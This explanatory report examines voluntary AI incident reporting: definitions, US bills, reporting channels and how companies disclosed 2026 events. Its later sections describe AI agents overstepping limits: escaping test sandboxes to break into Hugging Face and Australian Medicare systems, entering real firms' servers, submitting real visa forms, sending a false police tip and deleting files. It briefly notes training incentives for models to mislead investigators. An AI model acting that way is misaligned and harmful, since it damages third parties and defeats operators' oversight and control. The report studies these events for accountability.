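# Voluntary reporting of AI incidents: whether it works, what it costs and when incidents should be made public

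## What counts as an AI incident, and what is a voluntary report?

Voluntary reporting of AI incidents means telling someone, without a legal duty to do so, that an AI system has failed or nearly failed. The reporter may be the company that built the system, a business that uses it, an outside researcher or an ordinary user. The report may go to a government agency, an industry body, the people affected or the public. Aviation, nuclear power and health care have long collected incident reports, some required by law and some voluntary. Researchers, companies and legislators are still working out how much of that practice applies to AI.

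Incident reports serve two purposes. Engineers can learn from them and prevent a repeat, and authorities can use them to hold someone responsible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few attempt both, because the two purposes require conflicting designs. A company that expects to be fined for what it reports will not be candid. Voluntary schemes tend to prioritise learning.

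Wei and Heim reviewed 54 articles, laws and other documents and concluded that, as of July 2025, there was still no consensus on what an AI incident is. Many authors define an incident by its effects, as an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Others define it by its cause, such as a failure, an error or an accident. The choice matters most for misuse. When software produces the fake voice recording a fraudster asked for, it has worked as designed, so only a definition based on harm would cover the event. Authors also disagree about whether to include near misses, worrying test results and events before a model's release. One paper in the review also counted events in which AI had brought a benefit.

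A useful definition of an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The definition includes crossed limits because in several of the events that AI companies disclosed in 2026, a system went somewhere it was not allowed to go but hurt nobody.

### From hazard to harm

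Wei and Heim sort everything that a scheme might collect into four successive stages, adapted from older work on industrial safety. Their example of a near miss, a political deepfake, can be extended to illustrate all four. A *hazard* is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, such as a video model's ability to produce a convincing fake of a politician. The hazard becomes a *situation* once the system is in an environment where the harm could happen, for instance when the developer releases the model to the public. In a *near miss*, a user makes the fake, but social media platforms take it down before it spreads. In a *harm event*, the fake spreads and causes harm.

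Hazards and situations are ongoing conditions that can exist before anything has happened. Wei and Heim call them issues, and other writers call them flaws. An AI flaw, as the term is now commonly used, is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. Near misses and harm events, by contrast, happen at a particular time. Wei and Heim count both as incidents, but many others reserve that word for the more serious events and treat near misses separately.

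Different people are in a position to report incidents and flaws. Users and victims know about incidents because the consequences tend to be visible, although someone still has to trace them back to an AI system. Finding a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone takes a deliberate search, so these reports come from outside testers who evaluate the model or "red-team" it, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weak points. A scheme with a form for only incidents or only flaws will miss what the other group knows.

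A scheme's reporting threshold also determines how many reports it gets. Wei and Heim cite a study of one hospital's MRI department in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate from elsewhere in medicine that near misses outnumber harm events by up to 300 to one. They leave open whether AI incidents follow the same proportions. If the proportions are similar, almost all reports to a scheme that accepts near misses will be about near misses.

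One boundary of the near-miss stage is unclear. Wei and Heim write that harm fails to occur "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control", such as the platforms' moderators in the deepfake example. On that reading, it is a near miss when a model complies with a dangerous request and a human reviewer happens to catch the output, but not when the model refuses, because its own safeguard worked.

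### Safety, security and control

A second set of terms classifies incidents by their cause. In a safety incident, the AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or nearly does, with or without an attacker. In a security incident, someone attacks or compromises the AI system or the information it holds. Wei and Heim add a third type, the rights incident, in which a system violates someone's legal, civil or human rights, as a discriminatory hiring tool might.

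The types overlap. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safeguards, is a security incident, and if the jailbroken model then helps damage someone's property, it is also a safety incident. Wei and Heim still think the distinction is worth keeping because the two types need different handling. Developers can often patch a security flaw, and publishing its details too early may help attackers. Safety failures are probabilistic and rarely have a clean fix, and other developers need to know about them.

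Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis tried to write the distinction into U.S. law with the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill defined an AI safety incident as an event that raises the risk that an AI system's operation will cause physical or psychological harm, or will endanger life, health, property or the environment. It defined a security incident as an event that makes it more likely that a third party can extract information about how a system behaves, or easier for a third party to manipulate the system. Neither definition requires actual harm, so both include near misses. Read literally, they also include some situations, such as the release of a dangerous model, because the release is an event that raises a risk.

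Neither type quite fits an AI agent, a system that can take actions by itself with software tools, when it oversteps its task without hurting anyone and without an attacker's help. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supplied a term for that case in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's safeguards, or its explicit or implicit rules, for limiting the task or keeping humans in oversight. It may happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if no outsider is harmed. A *control near-miss* is an event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

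The agencies' full term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the phrase that the Trump administration's documents of autumn 2026 use where others say AI. It makes the subject sound more remote than it is. The agencies define an SI agent as a generative model with software that gives it tools and lets it act, and they set no threshold of intelligence.

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), or responds to a secret trigger that someone deliberately built into the model, it has followed an instruction from the wrong person, and the agencies do not treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends this distinction. A jailbroken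 agent can produce similar headlines to an agent that oversteps by itself, but only the jailbroken agent had someone trying to make it misbehave.

That distinction makes sense for anyone who wants to know whether a model can be trusted when left alone, but it can be hard to apply. To the people affected, a hijacked agent looks the same as one that misbehaved on its own. Only a record of what the agent had read can separate the two, so a company may have to finish part of its investigation before it knows which kind of incident occurred.

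The agencies also compare control incidents, which originate with an AI system, with the older category of cybersecurity incidents, which target information or an information system. An agent that breaks into another firm's computers without being told to causes both. But a control incident need not involve computer security, as when an agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission.

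### Reporting, sharing and responding

The word "reporting" is almost as loose as "incident". Wei and Heim found that writers on AI policy use "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has tried to pull the terms apart, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates three activities:

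- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. No single event triggers it, everyone both gives and receives, and it depends on trust.
- **Incident reporting** starts with an event that meets set criteria. The information runs one way, usually from a company to an authority, within a fixed period, and usually because a law or an agreement requires it.
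- **Incident response** is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, in real time, mostly by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

A voluntary incident report doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because a specific event prompts it, as with reporting, but the company chooses to provide it, as with sharing. The Forum briefly acknowledges that companies may also report to authorities voluntarily, but it prefers sharing channels for near misses and minor incidents. It argues that a broad definition of a reportable incident would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that companies will tell their peers less about problems if doing so triggers a legal duty to report them.

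Both reasons are good, although they come from companies that would have to comply with any mandate and so have an interest in a narrow one. The arrangement also has a drawback that the Forum does not mention. So far, the Forum's members have shared information with each other, so a near miss shared this way reaches a firm's competitors but may never reach the government or the public.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

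Wei and Heim call reporting voluntary if people generally face no formal consequences for reporting or for failing to report, and mandatory if an authority requires it and failing to report may bring civil or criminal penalties. Many arrangements are possible between the two.

In the loosest form of voluntary reporting, nobody is expected to report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a private organisation, takes submissions from anyone, and nothing happens to those who don't submit. A signed agreement is somewhat more binding. In March 2025, the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share certain kinds of safety information with one another. A firm that has signed has something to lose if its partners find out it stayed silent.

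Political pressure can constrain companies more than a signed agreement does. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". The task force cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Within about a week, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten key practices, including "Notify Government", and labelled all ten voluntary.

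So two parts of the same administration described much the same act in the same month, one as compulsory and the other as optional. By Wei and Heim's test it was still voluntary, because there was no stated penalty for not reporting, though a company's lawyers might still have seen a risk in staying silent.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have twice tried to have NIST study whether voluntary reporting is worth having and what it costs. The first attempt was the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9720), which Deborah Ross introduced in the House in September 2024 with Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer. NIST would have convened companies, academics, civil society groups and federal agencies to agree on definitions, assess the "usefulness and cost-effectiveness" of voluntarily tracking "substantial" AI security and safety incidents, and develop norms for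 reporting, including when to make an incident public. NIST would have had three years to report back and would have gained no new enforcement powers. The bill would also have added AI weaknesses to the National Vulnerability Database, the federal catalogue of known security holes in software and hardware.

The House science committee approved the bill by voice vote that same month. Lawinski (2024), in *Congress Advances Bill to Add AI to National Vulnerability Database*, reported that some members wanted terms such as "substantial artificial intelligence security incident" clarified to improve the bill's chances. The bill defines an AI security vulnerability, but not "incident" or "substantial". The Supreme Court had just overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so Congress could no longer rely on agencies to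 fill such gaps.

The complaint would be stronger against a mandate, because a company can break a vague reporting duty without knowing it. H.R. 9720 imposed no duty on companies, and it made agreeing on definitions one of the first jobs of the group that NIST would convene. The greater risk was that the group would spend three years defining terms. Congress never found out whether it would, because H.R. 9720 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. So did the Senate bill, which would have given NIST one year to build a voluntary public database of AI incidents.

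Ross introduced another bill in 2026, H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), a replacement text dated 20 June, keeps the assessment of usefulness and cost-effectiveness and the work on disclosure norms. It drops the word "substantial" and instead has the group that NIST convenes set criteria for which incidents to track, so that group, rather than Congress, would still have to settle the threshold.

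The larger change is the attention to flaws. The June text defines an AI flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw doesn't require malicious intent or harm. NIST would have to develop a system for reporting flaws voluntarily, including a national database, or find a research institution to do it. For incidents, NIST would only convene a group to consider a reporting process. Two years after the committee's complaint, Ross's text still doesn't define "incident", which is harder to define than "flaw". It leaves that to the group, along with eight other terms including "hazards", "accidents", "adverse events" and "catastrophes".

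The House Science Committee's summary page for *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists no vote and refers readers to Congress's website for the bill's progress. The bill will lapse, as its predecessor did, unless it becomes law before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

### One event under several definitions

An episode at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, shows how much these definitions differ. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on the State Department's live website and submitted it. A department official told Curi and colleagues that the model had filed one visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August, that the department had processed none of them, and that the model had not compromised any of the department's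 systems. Anthropic made this kind of behaviour public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which has a category for submitting "a sensitive form on a real website" and rates the impact of every case in that category as minimal.

| Definition | Does the event fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss (Wei and Heim) | Probably | False applications could have done harm; the department did not process them |
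| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Yes, if "significant" | Nobody told the model to use the live site, and doing so broke the limits of the test |
| Cybersecurity incident (federal definition) | Arguable | No break-in, but possibly a breach of law or of acceptable-use rules |
| AI safety incident (Senate bill) | Probably not | Hard to see a raised risk to life, health, property or the environment |
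| AI security incident (Senate bill) | No | No third party extracted information or gained any hold over the model |
| Substantial incident (H.R. 9720) | No answer | The bill defines neither word |
| AI flaw (H.R. 9333) | Yes, the behaviour behind it | It allowed a breach of an implicit policy; harm and malice are irrelevant |

Whether the event was a near miss depends on what counts as harm. Wei and Heim use the word broadly, and someone who counts the time officials spent dealing with 20 bogus applications would move the event up to the last stage. NIST, NSA and CISA don't have to settle that question, because the model had already crossed the boundary when it pressed "submit". That made the event more than a control near-miss, even if little came of it. Two companies with identical logs could therefore publish different totals if one applied the Senate bill's definition and the other applied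 the agencies'.

The cybersecurity classification is the least clear. Hoefer writes that this was not a conventional intrusion, and the State Department's account supports him. But the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of law and of acceptable-use policies, and the task force described the events that Anthropic disclosed to it as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. If that description applies to the visa forms, they qualify.

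Classifying the behaviour as a flaw matters most for prevention. The model sent one form in May and 19 in August, so a report on the behaviour behind the first could have come in time to prevent the rest. But someone would have had to notice the first form, and Anthropic did not discover the submissions until late September.

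## Which voluntary channels for AI incidents exist, and what do they collect?

A company in Anthropic's position has no single place to report something like the visa forms. Sean McGregor, who began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoped that companies and governments would collect their own incidents and pool them. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this "has not materialized in the way we hoped". Instead, there are a few channels that barely overlap: public collections of news stories, two closed exchanges among organisations, and two ambitious designs that have not yet been put into practice.

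### Collections of news stories

Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Its examples of incidents include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that causes a market crash and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. Most submissions point to news articles. An editor decides whether the event qualifies, gives it a number if it is new, and files later articles about the same event under that number. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor directs, maintains the database, and anyone can search it or download it in full.

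*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering up to 1618. They had added 109 in the previous three months (Atherton's May roundup) and 108 in the three months before that (Atherton's February roundup). The largest group among the 148 was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical machines accounted for 18. AI agents and AI-assisted hacking, the group closest to what AI companies disclosed about their own models in 2026, accounted for 11.

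Those numbers don't show how often AI incidents happen. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, says fake videos around an election there prompted a search back through the local press for cases that foreign media had ignored. The search was worth doing, but the resulting count reflects where an editor looked more than where AI causes harm. McGregor calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", but the Kosovo cases support Atherton's more cautious view. The skew also affects anyone who builds on the data, such as MIT, whose incident tracker uses a language model to classify the database's raw reports.

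The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository works in much the same way. Charlie Pownall started it in 2019, and volunteers help maintain it. Anyone can suggest an entry or read the collection, which held more than 1,000 entries by 2024. Because it includes controversies, a system can be listed when people object to it, even if it has not failed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is almost entirely automated. The monitor draws on a feed of news articles. Software labels each event as an incident or a hazard, and writes both the summary and the reason for the label. The monitor listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards when its newest entry dated from 29 September, and about 18,935 in mid-November 2026, so it grew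 by some 940 entries in six weeks. By comparison, the AI Incident Database had added 365 in nine months.

The OECD reaches that volume by counting loosely. Its monitor listed ten entries for 10 November, which the software labelled as six incidents and four hazards. One incident was a British fraudster's use of ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, which any definition would include. Another was the airline Qantas's decision to cut 850 jobs, which the software classed as a violation of labour rights. The four hazards were Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, Western unease about China's automated ports, a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to a draft law, and a forecast of job losses in Germany. None of the four involved an AI system nearly causing an accident. The total also rises as more is written about AI. The OECD points out that incidents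 have been getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news.

### What journalists never hear about

In *Message Incoming*, a policy proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) judged that the incidents in press-based collections are "likely a small fraction of the total". Nobody knows the total, so the fraction can't be calculated. An incident reaches these collections only if somebody notices that something went wrong, traces it to an AI system and tells a journalist, and the journalist thinks it worth a story.

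In November 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded that Claude had deleted a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered them. Other people presumably lose files to AI assistants too, but few of these cases make the news. The visa forms were even harder for a journalist to find, because there was no victim to complain and Anthropic itself took months to notice them.

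News stories also arrive late. One entry in the AI Incident Database's summer batch concerns an operation in May 2023, in which an AI-enabled navigation system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke. Stories seldom include the details an engineer would need to prevent a repeat, such as the model's version, the instructions it received or a log of its actions. Croxton and colleagues concluded that these collections suit public accountability better than government analysis. That is fair, but accountability is valuable because a company cannot keep an incident out of a press-based database simply by declining to report it.

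### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

The companies that build the most capable models have logs that journalists don't. Under the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement, only the six member companies contribute information, and so far only they receive it. The Forum set up the legal and technical arrangements for sharing it, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

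Whatever a member shares has to fit one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as a new jailbreak or a way to poison a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning information about who is trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and how.
- "Capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

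These are all conditions or adversaries, and the agreement has no category for events. If a member's agent broke out of a test, the member could share the flaw that let it out or the capability it had displayed, but a full account of what happened would go beyond either. Members may well share that account anyway, but the agreement reads more like a channel for flaws and threats than for incidents.

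Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security. They may improve their threat detection, safeguards, monitoring, model evaluations and incident response plans. They may also use it for safety research, internal safety policies and checks of their own systems for weaknesses. They may use it in model development only where this serves safety, for instance to generate artificial training data that closes a known gap. Members therefore may not use a rival's disclosure for commercial advantage. The nine purposes do not include publishing the information or passing it to a regulator.

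The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". In its brief, the Forum does not name any of those improvements or report how many items the members shared, how many came from each category or how many fixes followed. The claim is plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and an early warning saves time. But the only public evidence for it is the Forum's own statement. The Forum promises more updates in the coming months.

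The events of July 2026 would make a good test of the Forum's information sharing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a test and taken data from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had attacked real targets during evaluations. Both companies belong to the Forum. If OpenAI's warning reached Anthropic through the Forum before it reached the newspapers, the Forum could say so without revealing any secrets, and that would be better evidence than the word "concrete".

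### MITRE's exchange for security incidents

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a channel called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Anyone can report an incident involving an AI system in use. MITRE anonymises the data and shares it with a community of contributors, and it considers organisations for membership of that community if they submit incidents. This gives companies a selfish reason to report, because they may learn about other companies' incidents in return.

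The channel grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The channel is a more obvious place to report a stolen model or poisoned training data than to report an agent that exceeds its authority without an attacker's help.

McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents too. Officials and companies have shared data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and both sides broadly agree that they benefit. A record of harms is much harder to agree on because it could increase a company's legal liability. McGregor adds that governments should label the collection as security data so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI incidents. The advice is politically shrewd, but a government that stopped at security incidents would leave out most of what the AI Incident Database contains.

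### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the most detailed design for a new channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August, within weeks of the July escapes. The chipmaker NVIDIA had launched the alliance on 27 July to develop open security tools for AI, and it had more than 120 member organisations by the time of the proposal. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting, and one of them had been a victim of OpenAI's models. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on the draft and cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent.

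The draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) would require members to report any agent that enters someone else's system without authorisation, such as one that breaks into another firm's server during a test. Members would also have to report certain near misses, and any agent that breaches confidential information or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. These rules would apply even if the team had believed the target was a simulation, because intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable."

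The member would preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool calls and credentials, and tell the affected firm as soon as possible. If customers' data had credibly been exposed, it would have 72 hours to tell them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The member would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allowed, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

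SAFE, meanwhile, would compare the case with others and look for recurring failures. Its reviewers would ask, for example, whether a cloud provider or testing contractor had undone a safeguard that everyone else relied on. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) gives examples of advice that might come from a case like the one above: blocking an agent's outgoing network connections by default, listing the targets it may access, and stopping it automatically when its permissions are unclear. SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules for other companies to run on their own systems.

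Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would take on duties and deadlines. In that respect, it is more like a signed agreement than an open database. The draft does not offer members a formal safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that their reports will not be used against them.

The drafters want SAFE to be neutral, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Model developers, businesses that use AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". NVIDIA's alliance moved under the Linux Foundation's governance on 2 September.

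Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, doubts that this is neutral enough. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Accascina argues that aviation reports go to NASA, a public body that can't punish anyone and has no commercial stake, whereas SAFE has no equivalent and whoever runs it will end up defining what an AI incident is. Accascina compares it with the internet's system of names and addresses, which the US government began to move into private hands in 1998. The resulting dispute over international legitimacy wasn't settled until 2016. Accascina proposes that public-interest institutions such as the OECD help design the categories and get access to the anonymised lessons, without a veto or a right to read confidential reports.

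Accascina is probably right that categories become hard to change early on, but SAFE's membership is a more immediate problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, and The Stack reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members. Two of the Forum's six members do belong to SAFE. Microsoft was a member from the start, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* names Amazon as a new member. If the draft had taken effect the day it was published, the two companies whose models had escaped in July would have had no obligations to SAFE.

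SAFE had not taken effect by early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented it as a request for comments.

### The federal hub that Congress did not create

In June 2024, Croxton and colleagues proposed a different arrangement, a government-run AI Incident Reporting Hub that would accept voluntary reports from companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public. The Hub would adopt the OECD's broad definitions of incident and hazard, so a laboratory could report a dangerous capability it found in its own model before release. NIST would probably run the Hub, because it works closely with companies and has no power to punish them.

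The reporting form would accept a lot of information but require very little. Reporters could choose to give their names only to the Hub's staff. The government would see the sensitive technical details, and the public would see a less detailed version. Contributors who shared a redacted copy of their report with others would get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports, much as in MITRE's scheme. Employees who reported their own company would need protection from retaliation, which neither the Forum's agreement nor the press-based databases address.

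Croxton and colleagues estimate that the Hub would cost $10–25 million a year. Congress has not created it, and Ross's 2026 bill, H.R. 9333, would not create it either.

### How the channels compare

| Channel | Who may report | What it takes | Who receives it | Who can read it | How much has come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Incidents, mostly from the press | Its editors | Everyone | Numbering at 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
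| AIAAIC Repository | Anyone | Incidents and controversies, mostly from the press | Its editors and volunteers | Everyone | More than 1,000 entries by 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers news articles | Incidents and hazards | OECD | Everyone | About 18,935 in November 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Flaws, threats and capabilities of concern | The other members | Members | No figure in the Forum's brief |
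| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Incidents in AI systems in use, with a focus on security | MITRE | Contributors, after anonymisation | Unclear |
| SAFE | Members | Agent incidents and certain near misses | SAFE | Reports confidential; some findings public | Still a draft in September 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Hub | Anyone | Incidents and hazards, including dangerous capabilities | Probably NIST | Government in full, public in part | Never created |

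Voluntary channels cover near misses poorly. SAFE and the Hub would both accept them, but neither was operating when last described. The Forum recommends channels for sharing near misses, but its own agreement covers them only when they expose a flaw, a threat or a worrying capability. The OECD's hazard category also includes forecasts and lobbying, so it doesn't isolate near misses. If near misses are as common in AI as in medicine, the public collections are missing the most plentiful source of lessons.

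Failures during a company's internal tests pose a similar problem, because the company is often the only witness. Justin Philip Flores, in a comment on Accascina's article, gives the example of ROME, an agent that a team at Alibaba was training. A cloud firewall detected the agent's escape. The team took it for an ordinary security incident until they matched the firewall's timestamps against the training records. They then mentioned it briefly in a much longer technical paper, and by Flores's account the press did not report it for months. SAFE's rule about supposed simulations addresses this kind of case, but only for companies that join.

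Users mostly report problems to the company that made the product. McGregor calls complaints, bug reports and flagged answers "incident analogues" and thinks policymakers have neglected them. A company can search its complaints to see whether a problem affected one person or thousands. A user who submits the same problem to a public database can offer only their own experience, and an editor has little to check unless a published account supports it.

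Developers of open models often don't even receive complaints. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer receives no logs. Matias and Zhang (2026) raise this problem in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, in a critique of New York's RAISE Act, which determines which models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They note that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

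Matias and Zhang propose judging risk by how autonomous a system is, where it runs and which tools it can use. They want everyone in the supply chain to report, from the developer of a model to the businesses that deploy it. That makes sense for open models, since whoever runs the agent is more likely than the developer to have the logs. They also propose making reporting cheaper, setting standards for analysing incidents and requiring investigators to document conflicts of interest. Their warning about reinforcement learning applies to every channel. This training method, which rewards a model for results, can give the model an incentive to mislead the people who test it or investigate its failures, and researchers have no reliable way to minimise this.

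SAFE comes closest of the designs so far to what Matias and Zhang describe, because it would admit hosts and deployers and treat open and proprietary systems alike. But it would still depend on organisations that choose to join. Someone who releases a worm from a home computer would not join, so the first report would have to come from a victim, who may not know that an AI model was involved.

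## What happened in 2026 when AI companies decided for themselves what to report?

In the summer of 2026, a US company whose AI agent broke into somebody else's computers could largely decide for itself whom to tell and when. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explained that no federal law required AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, although narrower rules covered stolen personal data and events that matter to investors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each faced that decision at least once. Their choices are the closest thing so far to a direct test of voluntary reporting, but the test is rough because politicians and journalists were watching all three companies closely from July onwards.

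### Hugging Face finds an intruder

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells in a more restricted form, and the other was a research prototype it never planned to release. OpenAI ran many copies of them as agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems took place on 11–13 July.

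Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the break-in on 16 July. Its staff could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but they didn't know whose it was. Hugging Face wrote in the announcement, quoted by Cyber Daily, that the language model behind the attack was "still not known".

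OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected strange activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

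### An email to Services Australia

OpenAI then searched its older records for other victims, and in mid-August it found some in Australia. In June it had given an experimental model a research task about government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into a non-public part of the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands and copied internal files. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account, including its finding that the model had not accessed individual patients' records.

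The Australian government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. The break-in happened early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its public address for reporting security weaknesses.

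Services Australia was slow too. Its staff checked that inbox once a day and got to the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays Guardian reporting that OpenAI had offered a briefing, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

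Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). He said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, Associated Press reported on 24 September (*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published four days later, OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its handling of the response.

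### Google says nothing until a newspaper asks

In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for AI companies. The test's target was a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and Irregular had left internet access open by mistake. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular told the AI companies concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, and only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them.

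Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Google had contacted the three companies, but Sabin's article doesn't give a date. Google may therefore have told the victims promptly while keeping quiet in public. The article also doesn't mention any notice to a government.

### Anthropic's forms and its false tip

Besides the visa forms that its test model sent to the State Department, Anthropic disclosed a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic had taken roughly two months to detect and report it. Both episodes were public by 9 October.

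| Event | Occurrence | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected party | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | EU's AI Office; date unclear | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare statistics | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Same email; prime minister's office about 19 September | By 24 September, by the prime minister |
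| Gemini and three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | By 18 September; exact date unclear | Unclear | 18 September, after a newspaper's enquiry |
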